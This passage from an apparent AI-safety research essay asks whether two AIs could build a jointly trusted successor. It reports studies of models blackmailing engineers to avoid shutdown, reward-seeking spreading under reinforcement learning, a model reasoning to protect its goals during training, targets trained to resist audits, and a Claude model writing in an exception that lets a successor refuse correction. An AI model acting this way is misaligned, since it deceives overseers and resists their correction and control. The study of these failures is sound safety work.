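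The successor would start with whatever traits A's base model had. The hidden route matters for traits that A's model acquired later, when A trained it into an assistant or an agent. A might not want to pass on all of these either. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that exploits flaws in its tests could pass on that habit through reasoning that looks harmless. A could gain this advantage unintentionally and end up with a successor that neither party wanted.

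B would have trouble detecting the problem because reading A's data might reveal nothing. B could have a model from a third family paraphrase A's text. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites research in which paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal. Shuffling wouldn't always be enough, though, since number frequencies alone carried much of the signal in Pythia. A and B could also start the successor from a base model unrelated to either of theirs, which should leave both with only a weak hidden influence on it.

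On-policy distillation might reduce A's advantage, since Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a shared base model in that setting. B's preferences could then reach the successor through the probabilities B's model assigns to relevant words. A's advantage could also be smaller for complex goals than for favorite animals.

Researchers could test the inference directly by training a Llama model to prefer safe bets and a Qwen model to prefer gambles, then checking that each can pass its preference to a fresh copy of itself through filtered numbers. They would adjust the two teachers until these effects were about equally strong, then train three students on an equal mix of both teachers' numbers. One student would be built on Llama's base model, one on Qwen's and one on a model from a third family.

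If the inference is right, the Llama student should become more cautious, the Qwen student should become more willing to gamble, and the third should barely change. If both preferences affected the Llama student equally, the Llama teacher would have gained no advantage from sharing its base model. The researchers would need many random seeds, control students trained on numbers from teachers without either preference, and a second round with the preferences swapped, in case one is easier to transfer. They could then repeat the test with ordinary text and on-policy distillation, which are closer to what developers would use to build a real successor.

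## Whether training can give a successor chosen goals

Even a successor free of hidden influence would keep both parties' goals only if its builders could train it to have the goals the parties had agreed on. AI developers already try something similar when they write a specification of how an assistant should behave and train a model to follow it. Each specification describes one developer's wishes rather than a compromise between two AIs, but the results indicate how closely a trained model can follow a specification.

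### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this tendency out of older Claude models. Its main tests were three "honeypots", scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

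The safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of conversations and included no cases in which the model used tools to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that when it did act this way, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including from science fiction about AIs. In one honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

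They first tried to fix the problem by training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI resists the temptation. They then tried adding ethical reasoning to the responses. Finally, they used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehavior in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
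| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

The advice data worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

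The training sets also differed in how well their effects carried over to other situations. In a separate automated audit for many kinds of misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had trained the public models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

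Kutasov and colleagues say that training on the test probably fixes a symptom without fixing the underlying problem. An example that shows only a refusal to blackmail someone is consistent with many rules, such as "never use private emails as leverage", "do nothing when a story looks like a trap" and "don't harm people to get what you want". Adding an explanation can rule some of them out. This is a plausible account of the results, but the researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

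In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, all written like ordinary text. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a grader scores them. But that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it didn't test whether the values would last if training rewarded behavior that conflicted with them.

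The models also showed signs of having learned about the values without fully adopting them. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Documents can even determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could still learn different values. Two parties to a merger would therefore have to agree on the explanations in the training data as well as the decisions. If every example gives A's project 60 units and B's project 40, the successor might learn that A has priority, or that each party receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. These rules would lead to different decisions if B contributed more.

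### How precise the training would have to be

In December 2026, seven months after the Claude study, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions.

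This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalized poorly, and identified the few methods that did better. But they measured success mainly with fictional scenarios and older models, so their results don't show that good advice and good stories would have prevented the later incidents.

Two parties to a merger would also need more precision than these methods have shown. Cutting blackmail from 65% to 19% is a large improvement for a developer, but few parties would hand over their resources to a successor that broke the agreement in a fifth of difficult cases. Even if a successor kept the agreement in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, which would mean about 10,000 violations over a million similar decisions.

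A compromise also requires training to reach a specific balance between goals. Anthropic wanted less blackmail, so any reduction in the rate was an improvement. If parties agreed to weight their goals 60 to 40, training would have to produce that weighting in every kind of decision, which none of these experiments attempted.

### How reinforcement learning can add a goal

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns high scores more common, whether or not anyone intended to reward it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader will reward, and these answers score 0.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the rest. If each round of training reproduced answers in proportion to their scores, the share of answers with this reasoning would rise to 22.6% after one round and about 85% after twenty.

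The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes this process. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average level = covariance of the trait with reward / average reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a very simple simulated learner. The reward depended on the quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with quality. Traits positively correlated with quality spread, negatively correlated traits declined, and a trait that no action displayed could not change.

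Researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one test, OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research asked a partly trained model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

A model may please its grader without mentioning it, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured the tendency by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain way of writing loops in code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

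grader gap = how often copy 1 uses the first style − how often copy 2 does

If copy 1 used it 80% of the time and copy 2 used it 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap.

They applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents instead put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small.

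The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and the early version's much less so.

The effect did not appear when vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project done during a training course that used versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models' training differed in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

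Varied training may make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, models mathematically why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. A model could succeed at a task by learning a trick specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. If it trains for 100 rounds on one task, it could practice either approach in all 100. If it trains for one round on each of 100 tasks, it can practice each trick at most once, but it can still practice working out what the grader wants in all 100. The toy model assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and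 transfers between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. It also assumes that getting better at a task's tricks doesn't improve the model's ability to work out what the grader wants, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that more varied safety training improved behavior. When they added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to training conversations, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools. Both findings could be right. Sincerely following an agreement is also a strategy that works across environments, so variety could favor either strategy over narrow habits. The outcome would depend partly on the grader. If it marks 5% of fair decisions as unfair, a successor that always acts fairly scores 95%, while one that predicts the grader's mistakes can score 100%. Kutasov and colleagues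 do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards that encourage it.

Neither A nor B would have chosen reward-seeking as the successor's goal, and both could lose from it. A reward-seeking successor might honor their agreement perfectly as long as they controlled the grading. Once it had taken over their resources, it could stop honoring the agreement or try to control the grading itself.

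Other unintended motives could produce similar behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least roughly as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a model that occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its answers will shape later training. It appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. A successor built from A's base model could reason the same way to protect A's goals, pretending to accept the compromise until training ended.

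### What the parties could check

Dai expected a new AI to be easier to verify than an existing one because both parties could take part in building it. If they trained a successor, they could inspect every document, every grader and the weights saved at each stage. They still couldn't determine its goals from the training data, and text written by one party's model can carry traits that no reader would notice.

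Apollo Research proposes a checklist that the parties could adapt. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer should be able to support four claims about attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control:

- Training did not reward such attempts.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to make them.
- The model never made one while working inside the company.
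- Monitors would detect any reasoning about one.

Outside inspectors are beginning to get the access they would need. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, but OpenAI sets the rules of access. A merger would need inspectors from both sides with at least as much access.

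Each party could also keep a set of test cases secret, because the Claude results show that a model trained on cases like the test can pass it without improving elsewhere. But secret cases would not expose a reward-seeking successor that recognized it was being tested and behaved well only during the test.

The belief-changing method might help, because it can reveal whose wishes a model follows. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests using the method to study other dispositions too. A and B could teach one copy of their successor that A prefers option 1 and B prefers option 2, teach another copy the reverse, and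 measure the gap between their choices. A consistent gap in A's favor on decisions that should be neutral would be a warning sign. However, the three test models had learned to please openly, and a successor hiding its loyalty might be harder to expose.

Audits search more widely, often by having one AI question another. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) hid instructions for unwanted behavior in target models and trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate them. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality and 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0 for investigation quality. Each score is for a whole investigation, so the results don't show what share of hidden behaviors the auditor would miss.

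Rosu and Wang's first attempts to train the auditor went wrong. Rewarding it for finding worrying behavior taught it to manufacture alarming findings, and rewarding correct verdicts taught it to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared pairs of investigations, especially once half of the training used targets with no hidden behavior. The trained auditor's scenarios still scored only 14.0 for realism, and an unrealistic scenario may alert the target that it is being audited.

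Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a set of test models on which current auditing systems largely failed when the target model had been trained to resist them. This case is more relevant to a merger, because if A secretly gave the successor a bias, A would also have a reason to train it to pass B's audit.

Interpretability could, in principle, provide evidence about a successor's goals without relying on its behavior. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which an activation monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Being aware of a grader is not the same as seeking reward, but a model that hid this awareness in its written answers might still reveal it in its activations. Such monitors are becoming more important because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems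 without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Detecting whether a model is thinking about a grader is much easier than detecting how it would weigh one party's goal against another's. The relevant activations may not occur until those goals conflict. If the successor came from A's base model, A's interpretability tools would probably work better on it than B's would.

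### Whether more capable AIs could do better

The AIs in Dai's proposal would be far more capable than today's developers, and AI systems are already good at some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting from the human researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

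This supports the prediction in *AI 2027* that training an AI to carry out a treaty could become easy. Two advanced AIs could write millions of cases in which their goals conflict, agree on the answers, and try thousands of training methods. They might also understand neural networks well enough to read a goal directly.

The counterargument is that this success depended on public benchmarks, which showed whether each fix worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems with such benchmarks partly for that reason, and they cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgment would let their errors pass. A benchmark for a compromise could cover only the conflicts that the parties had foreseen.

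*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs." Developers most need an AI to behave well in these situations, but creating one as a test would be reckless. A successor would face its first one when it had enough of its parents' resources to break the agreement and win. A gradual handover would delay that moment, but the parties would still be relying on good behavior in safe situations to carry over to a dangerous one.

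Greater capability would also help a successor recognize tests and conceal its motives. But the parents could examine it before it had any power, and could stop training as soon as something looked wrong. This advantage would shrink if the successor were much more capable than the parents, or if one parent had to rely on the other to interpret the results.

An AI that builds a successor may have its own preferences about the result. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train another model to accept correction by humans, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception that let the model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. In tests, the trained model never consented to the objectionable retraining. Claude later said it had probably copied the exception from a common idea, so the addition may have been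 an accident, and one user's anecdote is weak evidence that it was deliberate. But two AIs writing a joint successor's training documents would each have a motive to add such exceptions. The other party's reviewer could catch a single added sentence, but would have much more trouble noticing a slight preference spread across thousands of reasonable stories.
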